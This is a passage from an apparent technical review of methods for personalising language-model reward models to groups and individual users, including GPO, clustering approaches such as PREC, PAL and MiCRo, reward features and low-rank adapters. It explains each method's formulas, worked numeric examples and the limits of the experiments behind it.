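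Zhao and colleagues also applied GPO to individuals, treating each as a group of one. They picked 100 people from each of OpinionQA's 15 surveys, which cover different topics, and 30 answers from each person, using 12 as context and 18 as targets. After training on 40% of the people, they counted how often the option with the highest predicted share was the one a new person had chosen. GPO did better than the other methods across the 15 topics. They limited the comparison with separately trained models to the gun survey, because training a model for each of about a thousand people would have taken too much computing. GPO has looked weaker outside surveys. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested it on predicting which of two chatbot answers a user preferred, and it was right only 54% to 58% of the time.

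### What newer language models can do

The language models in these experiments are more than three years old, and two of the findings about them no longer hold in general.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 3,229 Pew questions to predict, from a group's description and a question, what share of the group chose each answer. They tested the models on OpinionQA, whose questions weren't in the training data. The average distance from the true shares was between 0.094 and 0.106, compared with between 0.138 and 0.173 for the best simple prompt that described the group. The improvement was about as large for age groups, which the training data left out, as for the groups it included. This approach needs no answers from the new group. Group descriptions didn't help GPO's small network, but they do help a language model trained on a great deal of text about the people described.

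GPO scored higher, since 0.946 corresponds to a distance of 0.054. But the two tests are hardly comparable, because GPO was given answers from the group it was predicting and had trained on other groups' answers to the same questions.

The other finding concerns examples in the prompt. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, partly on polls from October and November 2026, after all the models had finished training. It expresses accuracy as a number of respondents. A prediction is worth 30 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of 30 random people.

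On weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 without any examples predicted results about as accurately as a sample of 31 respondents would. Adding the real results of three other questions from the same survey raised this equivalent sample size to 38.5, ten questions raised it to 45.3, and half the survey, or about 29 questions, raised it to 50.5. In the first random split, adding the results from half the survey improved the predictions of all thirteen models tested this way. In 2023, such examples had made predictions worse.

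Real answers also helped more than extra models. Combining Claude Fable 5.2 with the other twelve models added the equivalent of only 1.5 respondents, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. This supports GPO's basic idea that a group's own judgments contain information a language model can't supply from general knowledge.

Earlier judgments help much more when they resemble the one being predicted. Surveys often contain series of similar questions, such as how popular each of several politicians is. When the prompt included another question from the same series, the number of respondents the strongest models were worth rose more than fivefold. Without one, four strong models gained 28% to 41% and the other nine gained 2% to 19%. Recent polls by other organisations barely helped. A developer who can ask a community only 15 questions should therefore choose ones similar to those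 to be predicted.

Bang and colleagues also predicted the answers of 20 demographic and political groups. The strongest model alone was as accurate as a random sample of 27 group members. Using the whole population's result as the prediction for the group was as accurate as a sample of 15. When the model received that overall result in its prompt, it was as accurate as a sample of 163. On a question that splits 60 to 40, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 9, 13 and 4 percentage points. The overall result evidently provides much of the information needed to predict one group's answers, so the missing comparison in the GPO experiments matters.

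Bang and colleagues didn't test GPO, so it is unclear whether a separate network like GPO's would still add anything to a current language model. Such a network may remain useful for communities whose preferences language models predict poorly. Even the best model they tested was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on the African, Latin American and global surveys, where fewer people are well represented online. Pew Research Center, whose polls supply much of the data for this research, said in 2026 that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

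GPO needs only a few context examples, but each one is a poll result, so somebody has to put the question to enough members of the group. Thousands of people answered each of the surveys behind OpinionQA. For a community that no pollster has surveyed, collecting 15 reliable examples could require hundreds of interviews.

### From a predicted split to a chatbot's answer

Zhao and colleagues designed GPO to replace a reward model, but they tested it only on predicting survey results. They list as limitations the multiple-choice format, the English-only data, and the possibility that a survey doesn't represent a whole group. They also describe how GPO could handle longer answers. If people rate answers, GPO can predict a group's rating and serve directly as a reward model. If people compare answers instead, each context example contains two answers, and GPO predicts which one the group prefers.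 For best-of-n sampling, it would then compare every pair and return the answer with the most predicted wins, which takes 120 comparisons per user question when there are 16 answers.

Surveys also record what people believe, whereas a reward model has to predict which answers they would like to receive. Someone who opposes higher taxes may still want a neutral explanation of a tax proposal. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a match on multiple-choice questions carries over to open conversation. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how groups respond, likewise treats fixed sets of answers as an incomplete stand-in for human behaviour, because they leave out interaction.

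Accurate predictions can also repeat a group's prejudices, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a chatbot to a group's preferences could make it less helpful or less safe. They add that someone could use a tailored chatbot to persuade a group's members to act unethically. Santurkar and colleagues had described OpinionQA as "a probe rather than a benchmark" for a similar reason. They wanted developers to use it to notice when a model misrepresents people, and advised against indiscriminately optimising for a close match.

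Even when a prediction is accurate and harmless, the developer must decide how to use it. Suppose GPO correctly predicts that a group splits 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers. Best-of-n sampling would treat these shares as rewards and always return the first answer, which half the group prefers. A distributionally pluralistic chatbot would give the answers in those proportions, so a random member would receive their preferred answer only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

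The most popular option can even contradict the majority's view. If 25% of a group strongly agree with a proposal, 30% agree and 45% disagree, then "disagree" has the largest share although 55% of the group is in favour. GPO's shares show this majority, but choosing the option with the highest share discards that information.

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) showed that groups can train GPO's network together without handing over their data. Each group trains a copy on its own answers, and a central server averages the copies. The resulting network scored about 4% higher than one trained in the usual way and treated the groups about as evenly. It needed 46% fewer rounds of training, but each round included six passes over a group's data, so the method reduces communication rather than computing.

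Srewa and colleagues gave larger datasets more weight in the average, which is a choice about whose answers count. Using the predictions as rewards in later work required a similar choice. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several rules for combining the groups' rewards. *APPA* (2026) gives every group some weight at each step of training, whereas an earlier method gave weight only to the group the chatbot currently served worst.

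To apply GPO to a single user, the developer first has to choose which group's prediction to use. The 22 groups in OpinionQA come from eight traits, so one person can be a woman, a Southerner and a Republican at once, and GPO may predict a different split of opinion for each group. GPO has no rule for choosing between these predictions, and even within one group, members often disagree.

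## Finding the groups in the judgments themselves

A developer can also have an algorithm group people by their judgments instead of their demographics. Two Southern Republican women can want quite different answers from a chatbot, and their past choices may reveal this difference even though their demographics match. The developer needs to know which judgments came from the same person, but doesn't need to know that person's age, religion or politics.

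*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) supports this approach. It infers a short written summary of each rater's values from their judgments, then clusters the raters by these summaries. Two, four or eight clusters predicted judgments better than the best demographic trait with a similar number of groups. Where a demographic trait did predict judgments well, the clusters largely reproduced it, although the algorithm had no access to demographics.

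Clustering also helps when each person has given only a few judgments. Ten judgments are too few to train a reward model for one person, but twenty such people together supply 200 for a shared model, provided they have similar preferences.

### Clustering users step by step

The simplest procedure describes each user with a list of numbers, such as the average embedding of the answers they chose minus the average embedding of the answers they rejected. The k-means algorithm then places K centres among the users, assigns each user to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The developer trains one reward model on each group's judgments. A new user judges a few pairs of answers and joins the group with the nearest centre.

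A few judgments describe a person poorly, and errors in those descriptions carry over into the k-means clusters. PREC avoids this problem by forming the clusters and training their reward models together. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed it for machines such as powered exoskeletons. Medical exoskeletons in the United States need software validation and clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer can hardly validate a separate control program for every user, but it might manage three or five.

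Users watch short clips of a robot moving and label each one good or bad. PREC starts with K reward models and alternates between two steps. It first works out how well each reward model k explains the labels of each user i:

L(i, k) = product over user i's labels of P(label, given reward model k).

The user joins the cluster with the highest L(i, k), adjusted for how common each cluster is. PREC then retrains each cluster's reward model on its members' labels, plus everyone else's labels at 5% weight to keep the models for small clusters from overfitting. PREC stops after eight rounds, and the developer trains one control program per cluster.

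The same calculation can assign a new user to a cluster. Suppose the user provides five labels, and the first cluster's reward model assigns each label a probability of 70%, while the second's assigns each 50%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.168 for the first cluster and 0.031 for the second. If the two clusters are equally common, the probability that the user belongs to the first is 84%.

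*Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* (Kim and colleagues, ICML) tested PREC on 30 simulated users who each weighed three qualities of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, differently. With 50 labels per user and five clusters, PREC had a silhouette score of 0.54. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The best method that described each user before clustering scored 0.27, even though it was given the three qualities that mattered. With two clusters, the scores were almost equal (0.64 against 0.62).

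With 50 or 100 labels per user, grouping users into three or five clusters generally worked better for them than one pooled model or 30 separate ones, both on average and for the worst-off 30%. This advantage depended on labels being scarce. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels for one simulated robot, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction once each user had supplied 500.

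A formula produced the labels in all of these tests, with no human participants. The noise that Kim and colleagues added to imitate human error changed at most 28% of the labels. The results show that PREC can recover groups from sparse labels when users' tastes are made up of a few known components, but real people's tastes may be very different.

### Blending a few prototypes

A strict division into clusters treats a person halfway between two of them as a full member of one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead describe each user as a blend of K prototype preferences. In one version of PAL, the reward for an answer y to a question x is

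r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) s₁(x, y) + … + w_K(u) s_K(x, y),

where s_k is the score from prototype k, and the user's weights w are never negative and add up to 1. To calculate s_k, a small network turns the answer's embedding into a new list of numbers, f(y). Another turns the question's embedding into a list g_k(x), which stands for the kind of answer that prototype k favours. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

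Suppose one prototype scores a long summary 0.8 and a short one −0.2, while another scores them −0.4 and 0.6. For a user who weights the prototypes 0.7 and 0.3, the long summary scores 0.44 and the short one 0.04. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this user has a 60% chance of preferring the long summary, which falls to 40% if the weights are swapped.

The other version of PAL uses an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. Each user has an ideal point a(u), and prefers whichever answer lies closer to it:

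r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a(u))‖², where a(u) = w₁(u) p₁ + … + w_K(u) p_K.

Here the prototypes p are themselves ideal points, and f maps answers and ideal points into a shared space where the distance between two answers reflects how different they seem to people.

In both versions, everyone's judgments train the networks and the prototypes, while each user's own judgments determine only that user's K weights. A newcomer's judgments are therefore used to estimate a few numbers instead of a whole reward model. For a simplified, linear form of PAL, Chen and colleagues prove that the part of the error due to having only m judgments from a newcomer shrinks roughly as √(K/m). Without prototypes, the number of judgments needed per user grows with the length of the embedding, which is often hundreds or thousands of numbers. However, the guarantee also requires the number of training users to exceed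 roughly the square of that length, or about 590,000 people for an embedding of 768 numbers. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer users may be enough in practice.

PAL's most striking result was on summaries of Reddit posts, where it predicted the choices of users from the training data with 92.8% accuracy, and those of new users with 91.6% after ten judgments from each. An ordinary model trained on everyone was 58.9% accurate for known users and 55.4% for new ones. An earlier personalised method reached 91% for known users but only about 55% for new ones, because it ignored their ten judgments and treated them all alike.

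This was an easy test, however. Chen and colleagues used a version of the dataset that defines preferences by length. The majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority the shorter one, so two prototypes fit the population exactly. In a similar test with images, one artificial group liked red tints and the other blue, and PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single model.

On real choices between AI-generated images, PAL scored 70.5% and the best earlier reward model scored 68.0%. PAL beat the earlier model even with a single prototype, so blending prototypes can't explain the lead. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little disagreement, because the raters follow strict instructions about what to prefer and a few people supply much of the data.

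### Why one Bradley-Terry model can't fit a mixture

If the raters belong to K groups, and each group follows a Bradley-Terry model of its own, the chance that a random rater prefers y to y′ is a mixture:

P(y over y′) = Σ q_k σ(r_k(y) − r_k(y′)),

where q_k is the share of group k. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a lower bound on the error of a single Bradley-Terry model trained on such judgments. However flexible the model is, it has to give one probability where the groups have several, and it pays for the difference. For any one pair of answers, the argument gives

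extra penalty ≥ 2 × Σ q_k (p_k − p̄)²,

where p_k is the chance that a member of group k prefers y, and p̄ is the average over all raters. If two groups of equal size choose y 90% and 20% of the time, the best single prediction is 55%, with an average penalty of 0.69 per judgment. A model that knew each rater's group would pay 0.41. The gap of 0.28 is slightly above the bound of 0.245.

The published theorem averages each group's probability of preferring the first answer over many pairs before comparing the groups, which can erase the differences between them. When both answers come independently from the same chatbot, every group prefers the first one half the time on average, so the bound on the extra penalty is zero. Applying the argument to each pair separately, as above, avoids this problem.

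The extra penalty measures the value of knowing a rater's group. Without that information, a mixture model can also do no better than 55% on that pair. It still has an advantage across many pairs, because it can fit averages that no single set of scores can reproduce, such as those of the five voters in the colour example.

Finding the groups is hard if the judgments are anonymous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that if raters must choose one of two answers and nobody records who chose which, no analysis can distinguish opposed camps from indifferent raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses earlier work that reached a similar conclusion and recommended richer feedback, such as a choice with three options. PREC and PAL rely on user IDs instead.

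MiCRo uses patterns in the questions instead of IDs. It adds several output layers, called heads, to an existing reward model and trains a small network, the router, to decide how much each head should count for a given question. The router is then trained on 50 examples per criterion to weight the heads according to a written instruction about what the user wants. In a test with nine criteria, MiCRo was 82.2% accurate, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. In another test with five criteria, it was 78.3% accurate, compared with 76.3%. The single model had no such instructions to learn from, so part of the gain comes from the extra information.

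The "groups" in these tests are criteria such as clarity and humour, and a single person can care about all of them. Shen and colleagues turned each pair of answers into several judgments, one per criterion, so a clear but dull answer beat a funny but muddled one on clarity and lost to it on humour. One head ranked the clearer answer higher every time but the funnier answer higher only 35% of the time. For another head, the figures were 38% and 96%. This shows that the heads in a mixture can separate conflicting criteria, but not that people fall into groups.

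### Clusters in real data

A small test of clustering on real raters is much less encouraging. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used the Reddit summary judgments of 21 raters, without artificial preferences about length. They learned an embedding for each rater, divided the raters into two clusters, and trained a reward model for each cluster. The two models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on all 21 raters.

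These differences show almost nothing. Guessing would give 50%, so none of the models had learned much. Shashidhar and colleagues used a single split into training and test data, gave no margins of error, and didn't try dividing the raters at random. They also compared the score of each cluster's model with the single model's overall score, not its score on that cluster, so one group may just have been easier to predict. The clusters may also be due to chance. The highest similarity they mention between two raters' 16-number embeddings is 0.45, but the most similar pair among 21 random lists of 16 numbers would typically score about 0.6.

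Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, found a clearer pattern in about 89,000 Arena votes, each for one of two answers. The votes covered 52 models from 2024 and 2025 and questions in 116 languages. A single Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to all the votes gave the winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of them. Rankings fitted to one language or language family had much wider gaps between models and predicted the votes they were fitted to far more confidently. Grok-4 came third overall but last in the ranking for the language family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

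Some of this sharpness may be due to chance, because a ranking fitted to a few dozen votes can look decisive by luck, and Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. They report that random groups of votes produced much smaller gaps. This suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation, but only to the extent that the random groups were as small as the language groups. The language groups could also differ for a reason that has little to do with taste, since a model may write better Portuguese than Thai. Either way, the finding is useful to a developer, who can recognise the language of a first-time visitor's question without asking for any judgments.

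Moondra and colleagues then looked for a small set of rankings to replace the single one. They counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the winner a probability of 65% or more. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

The numbers don't support that conclusion. Any vote agrees either with a given ranking or with its reverse, so two opposite rankings with wide gaps could cover every vote without describing anybody's taste. Five unrelated rankings with wide gaps would cover about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), since each has an even chance of agreeing with any vote. The five rankings the algorithm chose came from Thai questions, creative questions in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. Some of the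 candidate rankings were based on as few as 50 votes. Arena's data don't identify voters, so nobody can check whether the same person's votes keep fitting the same ranking. A fair test would assign each person to one ranking and use it to predict that person's later votes.

Film choices provide better evidence that clusters can help. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, used the viewing histories of 6,000 people to train a language model to pick the film a user would watch next. A common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, generates several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with their average. Their variant, P-GRPO, uses the record of the user's cluster c as the standard:

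advantage = (reward − average reward in c) / (standard deviation of rewards in c).

An answer with a reward of 0.5 counts as a failure in a cluster where rewards average 0.8 and as a success in one where they average 0.3. P-GRPO picked the right film 75.7% of the time and GRPO 71.9%. Putting everyone in one cluster gave lower rewards than using ten, and assigning people to ten clusters at random removed the benefit. The random assignment control makes this stronger evidence than the study of 21 raters. But Wang and colleagues formed the clusters from user profiles, and watching a film is different from judging a chatbot's answer.

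### How many groups, and who is left out

The developer has to choose the number of clusters, because k-means returns as many as it is told to, even if tastes vary smoothly and no real groups exist. If there are too few clusters, people who disagree share a reward model, but adding too many leaves each model with little data.

Chen and colleagues choose the number of groups by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts judgments left out of training. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of clusters and that about 20, which was also the best number by silhouette score, gave the most even results. Shen and colleagues found it safer to overestimate the number than to underestimate it, because surplus heads receive little weight, though the router then needs more examples. In PREC, the company sets the number according to how many control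 programs it can validate and maintain.

None of these rules guarantees a good fit for every user. PREC assigns each user to the best available cluster, however bad the match. PAL offers more variety, but in the version that adds up prototype scores, if every prototype scores y above y′, every blend does too. PAL will therefore get that pair wrong for a user who prefers y′, however many judgments the user supplies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest learning new prototypes as such users arrive. These users are also the initial motivation for modelling each user separately.

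A cluster can also fit its members too well. If enough raters reward abuse or dangerous instructions, an algorithm that groups people by their judgments may give them their own reward model. Shen and colleagues propose testing every head on safety data and switching off any that scores harmful answers highly. Wang and colleagues want users to be able to see which group the system has put them in, change it, or opt out. This is harder with learned clusters than with demographic groups, because someone must first work out what a cluster's members have in common.

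## The case for modelling each user

Even a well-chosen group can contain people who want opposite things. If its members split 51 to 49 over two answers, a chatbot can't satisfy everyone by always giving the same answer or by choosing between the two at random. Barreto and colleagues therefore want the chatbot to choose based on who is asking.

They show that, if the chatbot knows everyone's preferences, waiting can never lower the expected win rate. Let p(u) be the chance that user u prefers answer y to answer y′. Then

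average of max(p(u), 1 − p(u)) ≥ max(average of p(u), 1 − average of p(u)).

The left-hand side is what the chatbot achieves by giving each user whichever answer is better for them, and the right-hand side is the best it can achieve by giving everyone the same answer. Each user's better answer is at least as good for them as the one the developer would have fixed in advance, so the average over users can't be worse.

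If three users prefer y to y′ with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, giving y to everyone satisfies them 57% of the time on average. Giving y to the first two and y′ to the third satisfies them 90%, 60% and 80% of the time, or 77% on average. The second user remains hard to satisfy because their own choices vary, and no user model can remove that variation.

The guarantee no longer holds once a developer has to estimate the preferences. If a per-user model picks the better answer for each of these users with probability q, its win rate is 0.77q + 0.23(1 − q), which exceeds 57% only if q is above about 63%. The case for modelling each user therefore depends on learning people's preferences reliably from the few judgments they are willing to give.

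### Reward features

Barreto and colleagues split the reward model into a large part that all users share and a small part that belongs to one user. The score is

r(x, y, u) = φ(x, y) · w(u) = φ₁(x, y) w₁(u) + … + φ_d(x, y) w_d(u).

The reward features φ are d numbers that describe an answer y to a question x and are the same for everybody. The weights w measure how much user u likes or dislikes each feature. A feature might track length or formality, but nobody has to name it. Raters only compare answers, as in ordinary RLHF, and the developer records an anonymous ID for each rater.

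To build the model, the developer takes a language model and replaces its final layer with d outputs, one per feature. For each judgment by rater u, the training penalty is

−log σ(w(u) · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))).

Training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together, which favours features that help explain many raters' choices. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's d weights. Each judgment is then a list of d feature differences and a choice, so the fitting is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The problem is convex, which means the fitting can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

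Suppose there are two features, which happen to track detail and formality, and answer y is 0.8 higher than y′ on detail and 0.4 higher on formality. Nadia's weights are (1, −0.5), so she likes detail and mildly dislikes formality. Her score is therefore 0.6 higher for y than for y′ (1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4), which gives her a 65% chance of preferring y. Tom's weights are (−1, 0.5), so his chance is 35%. A pooled model trained equally on both users' preferences scores the two answers the same, because the preferences split evenly. The reward-feature model gives y to Nadia and y′ to Tom, so each has a 65% chance of preferring the answer they get.

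Fitting Nadia's weights from scratch shows why one judgment isn't enough. The weights start at (0, 0), which gives y a 50% chance of being chosen. When she chooses y, the procedure moves the weights along the feature difference, in proportion to the prediction error of 0.5. With a step size of 1, they become (0.4, 0.2), where the formality weight has the wrong sign. If she next rejects an answer that is 0.1 more detailed and 0.9 more formal than its rival, which the model gave a 55% chance, the same rule moves the weights to about (0.34, −0.30). Both signs are now right. Logistic regression repeats such steps over all of a user's judgments.

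### Tests on simulated and real users

Barreto and colleagues tested reward features on UltraFeedback, a public collection of questions with AI-generated answers, but replaced the original judgments with those of simulated users. They defined 13 measurable qualities of an answer, such as its length, its proportion of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the question. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each quality, so there were 8,192 possible users. The reward model received only the users' choices, not the 13 qualities, so it had to learn its own features. After training on 60 users, it adapted to 500 new ones.

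A pooled model correctly predicted the new users' choices 62.6% of the time. A model with 32 reward features reached 70.5% after ten judgments from each user and 76.6% after thirty, and it was more accurate when trained on more raters. When Barreto and colleagues made the users' tastes more varied, the pooled model became much less accurate, but the reward-feature model's accuracy hardly changed as long as it had at least 32 features. In best-of-n sampling with up to 40 answers per question, the simulated users preferred the reward-feature model's pick more often than the pooled model's, and the margin grew with n.

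The gain depends on using rater IDs from the start. Barreto and colleagues also refitted only the last layer of the finished pooled model to each new user, and it scored 62.9%, practically the same as with no adaptation. Training on anonymous judgments had evidently not produced the features needed to tell these users apart.

However, the simulated users suit the method perfectly because their tastes are weighted sums of a few qualities, as the method assumes. Training data were also plentiful. Each of the 60 raters supplied about 3,200 judgments, while a typical PRISM participant took part in about five conversations.

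On the same test, two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were given ten of a user's judgments in the prompt and predicted the user's other choices no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models' general training in what makes a good answer outweighed the examples. Bang and colleagues found that newer models do benefit from examples in their prompts, at least on survey questions.

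Another experiment used existing reward models in place of people. Eight of them judged answers from UltraFeedback, and ten judged answers from PersonalLLM, a collection designed for research on individual preferences. Each reward model took a turn as the new user, with the others as raters. After 50 judgments, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs of answers on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the result applies to divisive pairs rather than typical ones. They expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because each reward model already averages many people's tastes, but they didn't test this.

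*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents PReF, which has the same design as reward features, and tests it with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared pairs of answers to 30 questions. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15 were between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version personalised to the volunteer, who didn't know that the task had changed. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is encouraging, especially since the features came from synthetic data. But the test didn't include answers personalised to a different volunteer, so some of the changes may have appealed to most people.

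*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) includes the comparison that would settle this, but for personas instead of volunteers. It infers a persona's reward weights from pairwise judgments and uses them as the proportions for merging several expert models into one. It also uses the weights to train models to write summaries for two personas, one of them an emergency doctor. These summaries beat those of a model trained with equal weights and those of a model trained with the other persona's weights. The second comparison shows that the weights captured something specific to each persona.

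### More raters or more judgments from each

Barreto and colleagues also derive limits on how well such a model generalises from its raters to the whole population. Suppose that m randomly chosen raters give n judgments each. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between a reward model's average penalty on these judgments and its average penalty over the population is at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_judgments / n + V_users))], where g = ln(2/δ).

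The penalties range from 0 to 1. V_judgments measures how much the penalty varies between judgments by the same person, and V_users measures how much the average penalty varies from person to person. Extra judgments from the same raters reduce only the effect of V_judgments, so if a model suits some people much better than others, the developer needs more raters to measure its overall performance.

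The table shows the size of this effect for V_judgments = 0.04, V_users = 0.01 and δ = 5%. Every row uses 10,000 judgments in total, except the row with unlimited judgments.

| Raters | Judgments from each | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every judgment comes from a different rater. Developers shouldn't follow this literally, because they can learn almost nothing about a rater's weights from a single judgment. Barreto and colleagues apply the bound to new users by treating the fitting of weights as part of the model, which requires further judgments from each person. The sensible reading is that developers should collect enough judgments from each rater to learn their tastes, then add new raters.

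The formula above applies to a model fixed in advance. For a model chosen by training, g also grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models that the design allows. A per-user design allows more models than a pooled one, so it may need more data. The pooled model is the better choice if all users agree, because modelling them separately then brings no benefit. When users disagree, a per-user design can reach a lower penalty than any pooled model. Whether this gain outweighs the need for more data depends on how much users disagree and how many judgments the developer has.

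A further bound on the error, for a simple logistic regression, falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of raters, so quadrupling the raters halves the bound. The regression adds together separate terms for the user, the question and the answers, so it can learn that someone tends to pick the first answer, but not that someone likes long ones. The bound is therefore only a rough guide to reward features.

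### Shared rewards and shared adapters

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) arrived at almost the same design from research on recommendation systems. For example, a table of scores with a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 films has ten million entries. Most are unknown, because each user has compared only a few films. If every row is a weighted blend of the same five basic rows, the developer needs to estimate only 55,000 numbers (5 × 10,000 for the basic rows and 5 × 1,000 for the users' weights).

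There are too many possible chatbot answers for such a table, so LoRe replaces the basic rows with functions that can score any answer. In the experiments, an existing reward model turned each question and answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learned a matrix that converts this list into a handful of basic scores. A new user's reward is a weighted average of these scores, and LoRe only has to fit the weights.

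Unlike the weights on reward features, LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If one basic score rewards long answers, a user who dislikes length can't give it a negative weight, so LoRe needs another basic score that rewards short answers. Like PAL, LoRe also can't represent a user who prefers the answer that every basic score ranks lower.

LoRe's results on real people are mixed. Bose and colleagues tested it on PRISM with about four examples from each new user, and it predicted 71.0% of those users' other choices, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.7% for LoRe and 60.2% for a pooled model, also on PRISM, using a small language model. LoRe's advantage evidently depends on the set-up, possibly on the quality of the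 embeddings.

A personal list of weights can only rebalance the qualities that the shared network computes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, make a larger part of the model personal. Their method, P-ShareLoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a language model. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix W. In P-ShareLoRA, all users share B, and each user i has a separate W_i:

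Θ_i = Θ_initial + B W_i.

The matrix B determines the directions in which the model can change, and W_i determines how far it moves in each direction for user i. Changing the whole of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would take about 16.8 million numbers per user. If B has eight columns, an ordinary LoRA correction takes 65,536 numbers per user, and sharing B reduces this to 32,768. This is still far more than the 32 weights per user in the main reward-feature model, so P-ShareLoRA can express finer differences between users but needs more judgments to learn them.

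Liu and colleagues tested P-ShareLoRA on the five people who had judged the most Reddit summaries, using 5,373 training judgments from each. With Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model, it correctly predicted 74.65% of their other choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. It also did better than separate corrections for each person, so sharing information between people helped even with thousands of judgments from each, though the experiment didn't include new users.

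### Inferring a user's taste without fitting

All of these methods adjust numbers for each new user by trial and error. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network, called an encoder, to produce these numbers in one step. Like GPO, their method uses meta-learning and needs no retraining for a new user.

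The encoder first converts each of the user's judgments into a list of numbers that represents the chosen and the rejected answer. It then combines the lists into a description of the user, z. Because a few judgments leave a user's taste uncertain, the encoder produces a bell-shaped distribution q(z) instead of a single value. A second network takes a value drawn from q(z), together with the embedding of a new answer, and returns the score r(x, y, z). Training maximises

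average of log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises differences between q(z) and a standard distribution p(z), so the description of a user departs from p(z) only as far as the judgments justify.

The distribution also helps a developer decide what to ask. Poddar and colleagues choose the comparisons from which they expect to learn the most about z. In a simulated robot navigation task, this matched the performance of random selection with half as many questions.

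Users' choices between two items don't put their scores on a common scale, and this disrupts training when one system serves all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the item's Borda count within that user's preferences, so that every user's scores lie between 0 and 1.

The language experiments from 2024 were easy. In one, a simulated user judged UltraFeedback answers purely by helpfulness and another purely by honesty, and Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, variational preference learning was right 74.8% of the time, while a pooled model could do no better than chance. With four such users, variational preference learning was right 61.5% of the time and the pooled model 53.5%. Later tests with many users were less favourable. Bose and colleagues found that the method's predictions hardly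 improved as new users supplied more examples. Lee and colleagues point to a known failure called posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly everyone the same description because their few judgments are too weak to outweigh the second term.

Lee and colleagues combined an encoder with shared basic rewards in April 2026. Their method, variational reward factorization, turns each judgment i into an estimate of the user's taste, with a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i². It combines them by giving more weight to the more certain ones:

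μ_u = Σ(μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ(1 / σ_i²) and σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1 / σ_i²).

For example, if one judgment gives an estimate of 1 with variance 1, and another gives an estimate of 0 with variance 0.25, the second counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 0.2, with a variance of 0.2.

Each basic reward also has a mean and a variance. The method measures the distance between the user's distribution and that of each basic reward, and gives the closest ones the most weight. If basic rewards with substantial weight disagree about two answers, it moves the prediction towards 50%:

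P(y over y′) = σ(M / √(1 + πS/8)),

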